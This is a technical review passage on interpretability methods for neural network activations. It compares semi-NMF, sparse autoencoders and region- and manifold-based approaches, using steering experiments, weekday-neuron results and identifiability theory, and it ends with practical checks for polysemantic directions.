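Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output, which a cosine test cannot show. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, and checks whether the text becomes more related to the concept the direction is thought to represent.

The effect on the layer's own output is easy to work out. Each neuron i has an output vector vᵢ, and the MLP adds a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_d v_d to the residual stream, where aᵢ is the neuron's value. Adding t times the direction D_j to the neurons therefore adds

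t(D_j1 v₁ + D_j2 v₂ + … + D_jd v_d)

to the residual stream. What the later layers do with this addition is the part that only an experiment can settle.

Shafran and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continue the words "I think that" while they added one direction at a time. They used seven strengths, each chosen to change the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because a direction might suppress its concept, they also subtracted it at each strength. They generated eight continuations per setting, for a total of 112 per direction.

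GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either rating is low, so repeating "Tuesday" endlessly scores poorly. Each direction received the score of its best setting. To check the judge, people rated 50 examples, and their ratings had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's. This is good agreement for ranking methods, but 50 examples are too few to assess errors on particular kinds of concept in much detail.

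They compared semi-NMF with three alternatives:

- 100 randomly chosen directions per layer from Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of SAEs, in this case trained on MLP outputs.
- SAEs with 100 directions, trained on the same activations as semi-NMF.
- Difference-in-means, a supervised method. For each concept it takes 72 activating and 72 neutral sentences, averages the samples in each set and subtracts one average from the other.

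They report that semi-NMF beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means. The result against difference-in-means is the most surprising, because that method starts from examples of the concept. They argue that the average of the activating sentences also includes whatever else those sentences have in common, whereas semi-NMF can assign those shared features to other directions.

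The absolute scores are modest. On a scale that goes up to 2, semi-NMF in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.10 in layer 0, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in layer 31. Steering in the earliest layers often produced the concept but made the text less fluent, because every later layer processes the altered activations.

Keeping only 1% of each direction's entries seems to help steering, since keeping 5% or 10% gave lower steering scores in all five layers. For concept detection, 10% scored higher than 1% in four of six layers, though by margins much smaller than the spread. These figures do not support Shafran and colleagues' claim that 1% was also best for detection.

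For the later layers, successful steering does not show that a direction responds to the labelled concept in the input, because the labels came from the output side. The researchers computed which words a direction makes more or less likely and had GPT-4o-mini write a description from those words. A direction that raises the probability of "guitar" and "violin" gets a label about music, and the steering test then checks whether adding it produces text about music. All the methods had this advantage in the later layers, so the comparison between them remains fair.

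Neither experiment included single neurons or random directions as a control. Shafran and colleagues left out PCA because earlier studies had found it weaker than SAEs at steering. Without these comparisons, the experiments do not show how much of the performance comes from the non-negative coefficients and how much from using sparse groups of neurons.

### The weekday neurons

A separate experiment on days of the week gives the clearest evidence about how neurons combine. Shafran and colleagues generated 200 sentences about units of time and found a direction for each day. They chose this subject because earlier work had found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle, which needs more than one direction.

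They listed the neurons with the largest weights in each direction and counted how many each pair of directions shared. The directions for the seven days of the week had a common core of neurons, and those for Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the weekdays. Directions for other subjects overlapped little with any of them. Each day's list also included neurons that were in no other day's list.

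The researchers then amplified each group separately in GPT-2 Large, again after the words "I think that", and measured the change in the logit of each day's token. A logit is a token's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to an unchanged token by about 2.7.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
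|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | **2.0** | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | **0.5** | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | **2.5** | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | **4.5** | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | **1.3** | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | **2.4** | 0.7 |
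| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | **2.6** |
| Shared core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The shared core raises all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0, which multiplies their odds by about 110 to 400. Each day's exclusive neurons raise that day and lower the others, except that Thursday's also raise Wednesday by 0.6 and Saturday's also raise Sunday by 0.7. Tuesday's neurons mostly suppress the other days, lowering them by 2.2 to 3.3 while raising Tuesday by only 0.5.

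Together, these effects explain how a direction can have a narrower meaning than the neurons in it. The core neurons cannot distinguish Tuesday from Friday. If the effects were additive, amplifying the core together with Tuesday's exclusive neurons would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and no other day by more than 3.6. The actual effect may differ because the later layers are nonlinear. Shafran and colleagues do not report the combined intervention.

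The experiment is less informative about neurons with unrelated meanings. The seven days are so closely related that many people would call a neuron for all of them monosemantic, meaning "day of the week". A harder case would be a neuron like number 233 in InceptionV1, which combines with one group of partners to represent dog noses and with another to represent metal poles. The table also covers only the names of days, so it does not show whether the core raises "January" or "yesterday" just as much.

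### Factorising the directions again

The weekday directions suggested a hierarchy, and Shafran and colleagues looked for it by applying semi-NMF to its own output. They first factorised the activations as A ≈ C₀D₀ with k = 400. They then factorised the 400 directions as D₀ ≈ C₁D₁ with k = 200, and continued with k = 100 and k = 50. The full approximation is

A ≈ C₀C₁C₂C₃D₃.

After the last step, they adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent to reduce the error. The coefficients in C₁ show which of the 200 broader directions make up each of the 400 finer ones, and the later coefficient matrices do the same for the levels above. Multiplying the coefficient matrices links each broad direction to the original tokens, and they used those tokens to label it.

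In GPT-2 Small, directions for single days merged into directions for the middle and the end of the week, which then merged into one for "day of week". SAEs show the reverse, called feature splitting, in which a larger SAE often has several narrower directions where a small one has a single direction. Shafran and colleagues take the merging as a sign that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons and is not only a side effect of training SAEs.

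Some of the 400 directions must merge when only 200 are available, so the evidence is which ones merge. Merging Saturday with Sunday makes sense, but merging Saturday with a punctuation mark would not. The published examples from a broader data set also make sense, but the researchers selected them by hand.

They also ran a larger test without hand-picked examples, using 873 sentences about parts and members of 50 everyday things, such as the tyre of a car, and two levels with k = 500 and k = 200. For each broad direction with at least two finer ones beneath it, they steered with each direction and listed the tokens that rose most. In Llama-3.1-8B, the broad direction's top 50 tokens included an average of 46% of the finer directions' top 10 tokens, across 93 broad directions. In Gemma-2-2B, the average was 37% across 67 broad directions. For unrelated finer directions, the figures were 5%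 and 0%. The finer directions under one broad direction shared almost no top tokens.

The control is too weak to support Shafran and colleagues' claim of strong evidence that the hierarchy is a property of the activations and not of their method. The least-squares update computes each broad direction as a weighted sum of finer ones, so a broad direction should promote some of the same tokens as the finer directions with large weights, whether or not those finer directions belong together. A better control would add up finer directions chosen at random and measure how many of their top tokens the sum promotes. If the real broad directions promoted clearly more, the evidence for the hierarchy would be more convincing.

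### Semi-NMF and sparse autoencoders

Parekh and colleagues' version of semi-NMF, which includes a penalty on the coefficients, has the same objective and sign restriction as a standard SAE, such as the ones that *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

An SAE's encoder calculates a sample's coefficients in one pass, so the same encoder must work for every sample. Semi-NMF instead treats each coefficient as a separate unknown and fits it directly. This can improve the fit for a given set of directions, but each new sample requires its own small optimisation.

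It also makes semi-NMF hard to use on large data sets, since C has a row for every token. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on separating the meanings of polysemantic neurons, uses semi-NMF as a baseline with eight times as many directions as the layer has dimensions (an expansion factor of 8). *DUNE* had to limit the data to 400,000 tokens so that the coefficients would fit in a graphics processor's memory. For a layer with 3,072 neurons, these settings would require 24,576 directions and nearly 10 billion coefficients, or about 39 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training an SAE doesn't require storing all the coefficients at once, because each sample's coefficients can be discarded as soon as the SAE has learned from them.

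Shafran and colleagues tested semi-NMF with at most a few hundred directions and a few hundred sentences, a scale at which this problem does not arise. They say scaling it to thousands of directions would need more engineering, and suggest replacing the multiplicative update with projected gradient descent. Their results come from conditions that suit semi-NMF but not SAEs.

The matched SAEs were difficult to train with only 100 directions and so little text. With a weak sparsity penalty, the directions were active on too many tokens, and with a strong one, many were never active. The researchers trained 252 SAEs and compared 2,520 saved versions to find good settings. Semi-NMF still beat these SAEs, but this mainly shows that it works better on small data sets, which is useful to know for anyone studying a narrow topic.

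The public SAEs learned from far more text, but the choice of directions may have favoured semi-NMF. The researchers drew 100 SAE directions at random from a very large set, which probably includes many rare or obscure ones. The semi-NMF directions came from sentences written to express 20 clear concepts, which may have made them easier to label and steer with, whichever method was used to find them. A fairer comparison would match the concepts first, for instance by taking the SAE directions most active on the same 200 sentences.

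These problems are common in research on SAEs. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it harder to judge how effective SAEs are. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe semi-NMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and say that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited. Shafran and Geva also co-wrote that survey, so it is not an independent assessment.

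Some of the same researchers have since moved away from single directions. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation spaces of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions, each with a centre and its own main directions of variation. They report that this method often steers better than SAEs and outperforms other unsupervised methods on tests of locating and steering concepts. They argue that earlier methods can miss concepts with a more complex shape because they use a single direction for each concept across the whole space. This objection also applies to semi-NMF.

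## Why directions can stay polysemantic

Black and colleagues found that NMF directions looked largely monosemantic, and also wrote that "the basis directions still appear highly polysemantic". By "basis directions" they meant the neuron axes. But writers on matrix factorisation often use "basis" for the rows of D. *FACE* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers with NMF, calls them basis vectors. A reader used to that meaning could take the quote to mean that the NMF directions are polysemantic, the opposite of what Black and colleagues found.

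Neuron axes and NMF directions both sometimes mix several meanings, and the two cases call for different responses. Mixed neuron axes are the reason to look for other directions. A mixed NMF direction suggests that the search was flawed or that a concept has no single direction to find.

### From mixed neurons to mixed directions

Neurons that each respond to several unrelated things do not necessarily produce directions that do the same. Because every direction is a weighted combination of neurons, one might expect it to respond to everything its neurons respond to, and adding more neurons to make the mixture worse.

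This leaves out the case where the neurons share one meaning. In an imaginary example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car wheel produces the sample (1, 1), while a cat ear produces (1, 0). The direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 1 with the wheel and 0.71 with the ear. Its response is 1.41 for the wheel and 0.71 for the ear, so a later neuron with a threshold of 1 would react only to the wheel.

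The separation improves with more neurons. Suppose m neurons share one meaning and have no other meaning in common. The direction that weights them equally has a cosine of 1 with the shared meaning and 1/√m with anything that activates only one of them. The second cosine is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.1 for a hundred. The weekday neurons in GPT-2 Large work in a similar way. A core group of neurons that does not distinguish between the days becomes specific to one day when combined with that day's own neurons.

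The separation can still fail when several things occur together. A cat ear and a dog nose at the same position produce (1, 1), the same activations as a wheel. With a hundred neurons, many unrelated things would have to coincide to cause the same confusion.

A direction can also be polysemantic when every neuron it combines has a single meaning. In the three-neuron layer with p = (2, 1, 0) and q = (0, 1, 2), neuron 1 responds only to p and neuron 3 only to q, but the direction (1, 0, 1), which combines these two neurons, has a cosine similarity of 0.63 with both p and q.

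Two weaker claims are still true. The first is that a direction concentrated on a single polysemantic neuron also mixes that neuron's meanings. If u is a non-negative direction and a is a non-negative sample, both scaled to length 1, their cosine is u₁a₁ + … + u_d a_d. No term is negative, so the cosine is at least u_i a_i for any neuron i. A direction with a weight of 0.9 on the middle neuron must therefore have a cosine of at least 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.40, with both pure p and pure q, whatever its other weights are.

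The other reason is that non-negative weights cannot subtract an unwanted meaning. For example, a layer might have three neurons, each shared by two of the features f = (1, 1, 0), g = (0, 1, 1) and h = (1, 0, 1). The direction (1, 1, −1) scores 0.82 with f and 0 with g and h. No non-negative direction can score 0 with both g and h, because together they use all three neurons. The direction f itself scores 0.5 with both g and h. Feature f still ranks first, so the lack of subtraction causes leakage without necessarily spoiling the ranking. The coefficients in C do not leak in this way when the directions are f, g and h.

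### Too few directions

If the only samples are p and q and k = 1, NMF returns (1, 1, 1), the direction of their sum. This direction has a cosine of 0.77 with both samples, so cosine similarity to it does not rank one above the other. The squared error is 4, out of a total sum of squares of 10.

This merger happens because the two features are equally prominent. If p occurs nine times as often as q, the best single direction is almost exactly p, with a cosine above 0.999 with p and 0.22 with q. This direction passes the cosine test, but q is missing from the results. A small k tends to mix features of similar prominence and leave out weaker ones. A list of clean directions is therefore not evidence that k was large enough.

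The features that NMF leaves out may be important. *FACE* points out that NMF favours the directions along which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that help predict the class. *FACE* therefore changes the objective so that the network must also make the same predictions from the rebuilt activations as from the originals.

### Features that never appear alone

Even with the right k, the factorisation may not separate two features that always occur together. Suppose the features have directions p and q, and the samples are 3p + q = (6, 4, 2) and p + 3q = (2, 4, 6). With k = 2, the directions p and q rebuild both samples with zero error. So do the two samples used as directions, and so does any pair with one direction between p and 3p + q and the other between q and p + 3q.

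The direction (6, 4, 2) has a cosine of 0.96 with p and 0.48 with q. It would pass as a direction for p, although a quarter of the features' combined strength in it comes from q. A pure sample of q would reveal the mixture, because the true direction p has a cosine of only 0.2 with q, but a researcher who has only mixed samples can't run that test.

If the data also included a single pure sample of p, one row of D would have to be p, but the other could still lie anywhere between q and p + 3q. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) studies cases of this kind, in which the data determine only some of the directions. When a direction is suspected of mixing two meanings, a few new inputs that contain one meaning without the other can be more useful than a large number of ordinary inputs.

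### When the factorisation is unique

A factorisation is identifiable if every exact solution matches the true one apart from order and scale. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, described this geometrically. The k directions are the edges of a cone that must contain every sample and stay within the non-negative region. If there is space between the samples and the boundary of that region, many cones fit. Donoho and Stodden showed that only one fits if, roughly, some samples are spread over the faces of the region, where at least one neuron's activation is zero.

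Their examples were artificial collections of pictures built from parts. These collections needed separated support, meaning that each part covers some pixels that no other part covers. They also needed factorial sampling, meaning that the parts appear in all combinations. In a network layer, separated support would mean that every feature has at least one neuron to itself. This assumption is awkward because researchers use NMF when neurons do not have single meanings.

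The directions we find from the samples 3p + q and p + 3q depend on such an assumption. Neuron 1 has the values 6 and 2 on the two samples, and neuron 3 has 2 and 6. If we assume that each feature has a neuron of its own, these values give the coefficients of p and q up to scale (3 and 1 for p, 1 and 3 for q), and the correct directions follow. If we assume instead that each feature has a pure sample, we get the two mixed samples as the directions, and these also fit the data perfectly.

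Pure samples are the separability condition that Gillis describes for hyperspectral images. A later and weaker condition does not require them. Treat each row of C as a point in k dimensions, and consider the round cone of non-negative vectors c with

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≥ √(k − 1) ‖c‖.

C is sufficiently scattered if its rows generate a cone that contains this round one and meets a mild technical requirement. The same definition applies to D, using its columns (one per neuron) instead of rows. According to a theorem in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024), an exact factorisation is unique if C and D are both sufficiently scattered and k equals the rank of A (the number of dimensions that the samples span).

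With three features, six kinds of sample are enough to satisfy the condition on C. Their coefficients are (3, 1, 0) and its five rearrangements, so every sample mixes two features. With two features, the round cone fills the whole non-negative quadrant, so the condition requires pure samples of each feature. The p and q example is therefore a hard case, and real layers with many features could satisfy the condition more easily.

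*Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that every face of the non-negative region must have some samples on it. In practice, each feature must be completely absent from some samples. The backbone appears in every Swimmer picture, which is why NMF could divide it among the limbs.

The part of the condition about samples seems reasonable for activations on varied text, where most features are absent most of the time and appear in different combinations. A larger collection can also help. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that a taller matrix is more likely to satisfy the condition, at least approximately, if its rows are drawn at random from a suitable continuous distribution. Text is not drawn that way, however, and more data does not always help. For example, if an image network's feature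 for fur is active wherever its feature for dog noses is, another million photographs of dogs will not separate them.

The requirement that k equals the rank of A is harder to meet. A factorisation of GPT2-small's 3,072 neurons with k = 64 is only approximate, and the theorem does not cover approximate factorisations. Setting k to the true number of features would also break the requirement, because under superposition there are more features than neurons, and the rank cannot exceed the number of neurons. Khalafyan and colleagues add that the known classes of data with a unique factorisation are not stable under small disturbances.

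Barez and colleagues list uniqueness guarantees among the strengths of NMF in their survey. These guarantees depend on assumptions that we have reason to doubt in polysemantic layers. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* states that most data sets do not satisfy the strictest of these assumptions, separability for both factors.

### Superposition and the choice of k

If a layer represents more features than the factorisation has directions, some features must share a direction or go unrepresented. For the layer with f, g and h, one of the best factorisations with k = 2 has the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), with a squared error of 1. The first direction is f, and the second merges g and h, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. By symmetry, keeping g and merging f with h is equally good, as is keeping h and merging f with g. The random start determines which features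 are merged.

In a real layer the shortage of directions can be much greater. Even if GPT2-small's layer 4 represented only as many features as it has neurons, a factorisation with 64 directions would have 48 features per direction. The factorisation can still return single-meaning directions for common features if it leaves out rare ones, so a direction does not necessarily mix 48 meanings.

Raising k fixes mergers caused by having too few directions. With k = 3, f, g and h can each have their own direction. Raising k does not separate features that never appear alone. Also, once k reaches the number of neurons, the neuron axes become an exact solution again. For the samples f, g and h, both the neuron axes and the true directions give zero error at k = 3, but all three neuron axes are polysemantic.

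Rebuilding f takes one coefficient with the true directions and two with the neuron axes. A penalty on the coefficients would favour the true directions here, but plain NMF has no such penalty. Raising k can also make results worse, as it did for semi-NMF's concept detection in one layer.

### The same direction at different lengths

Cosine similarity ignores a sample's length, even though length can change what later layers do, and no choice of k removes this limit. Suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts 3 from the value of neuron 1 and applies a ReLU. If neuron 1 has the value 2 in the sample p, the later neuron returns 0 for p and 1 for 2p, although both have a cosine of 1 with the direction p. The subtraction matters because in a ReLU network without biases, doubling a sample would double every later value and leave the ranking of the classes unchanged.

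Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They recorded a hidden layer's activations for an image, multiplied them all by the same factor and ran the rest of the network on the result. The predicted class changed with the factor. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

Some people objected that the experiment is unfair because it pushes the activations far outside their normal range, where no one should expect meanings to survive. Black and colleagues agree, and argue that this supports their own theory. If a direction keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths, a complete account has to include the limits of that range, and the features-as-directions view does not.

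They predicted that scaling a sample up or down would change its class where it crosses many polytope boundaries, the places where later neurons switch on or off. The evidence only partly supported this. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original sample and the origin. The same dense shell appeared in every direction they examined, even random noise, but not in untrained networks. As a sample was scaled up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but its class still changed often. They conclude that the boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range within which a direction keeps its meaning.

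This is rather weak evidence that NMF directions are polysemantic. The experiment scaled whole samples, which contain many features, rather than the amount of one direction. Black and colleagues also note that the new class was often related to the old one, as with the two big cats. This looks more like a shift in degree than a second, unrelated meaning. The experiment does establish that a perfect cosine similarity cannot guarantee the same effect at every length.

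### Concepts that occupy a region

Two papers from 2026 argue that many concepts have no correct direction. In the cases discussed so far, each feature had one, even if NMF failed to find it.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues model each region as a Gaussian (a cloud of points with a bell-shaped spread) with ten local directions of variation around its centre. They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million samples from the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

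Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama-3.1-8B that covered uses of the word "National". Moving a sample towards the centre of this region made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. One of the region's local directions favoured sports leagues, and another favoured committees and congresses. Other regions covered a broad theme such as film genres.

Larger concepts often spread over several regions. Emotions, for example, occupied a neighbourhood with separate regions for happiness and surprise. The researchers used a language model to compare the themes of 670 regions with the themes of their three nearest neighbours. By the model's classification, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three. These rates are hard to compare with chance without a figure for randomly paired regions.

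They also tested whether the centres alone, which give a sample's location among the regions, carry the information that the model uses. They changed one property in Gemma-2-2B's representation, such as the continent a city belongs to, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For the continent, accuracy was about 86% with or without the local directions. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without them.

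A one-direction test can go wrong with regions in two ways. Cosine similarity compares only angles, so it can't distinguish two regions whose centres lie in the same direction at different distances from the origin. And if "emotion" covers several regions, a direction that points at the happiness region will score lower with surprise, so the test would pass it as a clean direction for happiness and miss that it belongs to the broader concept of emotion.

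### Concepts that lie along a curve

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts whose values change gradually, such as temperatures, ages, colours and dates. They used templates to write sentences that varied mainly in one such value, and recorded the activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations formed curves and curved surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved a sample gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" samples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the shape is more than a by-product of the plotting method.

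A simplified ring of weekdays shows the difficulty for a one-direction test. Place the seven days at equal distances on a circle around the origin. The direction for Monday has a cosine of 1 with Monday, 0.62 with Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 with Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 with Thursday and Friday. (A real ring would usually sit away from the origin, which changes these values.)

Semi-NMF can rebuild this ring with three directions instead of seven, because three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point on it with non-negative coefficients. If the first points at Monday, the second falls between Wednesday and Thursday, whose cosines with it are 0.96 and 0.83, and the third falls between Friday and Saturday. Turning all three by the same angle gives another perfect reconstruction, so a different random start could return directions near different days. None of these directions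 is a weekday concept by itself.

Bhalla and colleagues found much the same in SAEs. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens and counted how many directions each needed to reconstruct a concept's curve. Reconstruction kept improving well past the handful of directions that would, in theory, be enough to span the curve. This happened because the SAEs spread each curve over many partly redundant directions, an effect the researchers call dilution. For example, some directions for calendar years were active every ten years and followed the last digit, while others followed the decade.

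A direction that responds to 1967, 1977 and 1987 clearly represents years ending in 7 when seen beside the directions for the other digits. Someone who saw it alone might call it polysemantic or invent an explanation for those three dates. Bhalla and colleagues warn that inspecting directions one at a time can miss their meaning or suggest a false one. They also propose that curves partly explain why SAEs learn different directions from one run to the next, since several sets of directions can cover the same curve equally well.

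Cosine similarity does not help to put such a group back together, because directions that cover different parts of a curve can point quite different ways. The researchers took three directions for each of colours, days and temperature and compared five ways of measuring which ones belong together. Measures based on which directions tend to be active together, or tend not to be, recovered the groups, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, with only nine directions, and the researchers call grouping after the fact a workaround, which directions with mixed responses can disrupt.

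Neither paper tested NMF on neuron activations, but the argument should still apply because NMF also rebuilds samples by adding non-negative amounts of fixed directions.

### Checking a suspect direction

Mixtures have several causes, so it helps to start with the easiest check, which is to vary k. The researcher refits with a few smaller and larger values and matches directions across fits by cosine similarity. If the suspected mixture splits into two directions with unrelated labels, as (1, 1, 1) splits into p and q, k was too small. If it breaks up into single neurons, k is now too large. Trying a range is better than relying on one estimate. When Khalafyan and colleagues inverted 5% of the pixels in a collection of face photographs, the k that their rule recommended rose from 30 to 46.

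The next step is reseeding, or repeating the factorisation at the same k from several random starts. A direction that changes between runs may belong to a set that the data do not determine, like the answers for 3p + q and p + 3q, or it may cover part of a curve. Finding the same direction in every run does not rule out a mixture.

The researcher should then read samples from the middle of the cosine range as well as the top. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly are less varied in meaning than the rest, and that a neuron's different categories overlap across activation levels. No single band is therefore sure to contain a second meaning. The study covers only neurons, but the same precaution makes sense for directions. For the direction (6, 4, 2), pure q would appear at a cosine of 0.48, far below the top of the list.

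If the middle of the list shows two meanings, the next step is to split off the samples that score well and factorise them alone with k = 2. The subset contains fewer features, and the factorisation no longer has to use directions for the rest of the data. For the merged direction (1, 1, 2), the subset consists of g and h, and the refit recovers both exactly. If the subset contains only mixtures such as 3p + q, refitting cannot help, and the researcher has to find or write inputs in which one meaning appears without the other. If the refitted directions change from run to run while the samples form a smooth sequence, such as dates or temperatures, studying the group is more sensible than continuing to look for one correct direction.

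Intervention comes last because a mixed direction makes its results hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that changing a polysemantic neuron disturbs the causal pathways of every concept it encodes. The same is true of directions. If (1, 1, 1) is the only direction, the sample p = (2, 1, 0) has a coefficient of 1. Subtracting that amount leaves (1, 0, −1), which gives neuron 3 a negative value that a ReLU could never produce. Any change in the output might come from the loss of p or from this impossible value. If the directions are p and q instead, removing p from the sample p + q leaves exactly q.

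Activation patching, as Barez and colleagues describe it, replaces part of the network's activations with reference values and measures the change in some score of the output. The reference values can be zeros, averages or the activations from an altered input. To test a direction, the researcher would replace only the amount of that direction in the sample, on inputs that show each of its suspected meanings. If the replacement lowers the score for dogs on pictures of dogs and the score for poles on pictures of poles, the direction carries both meanings. If neither score changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have another route to the same answer. The test is also worth repeating with several amounts of the direction, all within the range that ordinary inputs produce, because it is the only one of the five checks that can reveal a direction whose effect changes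 with its strength.
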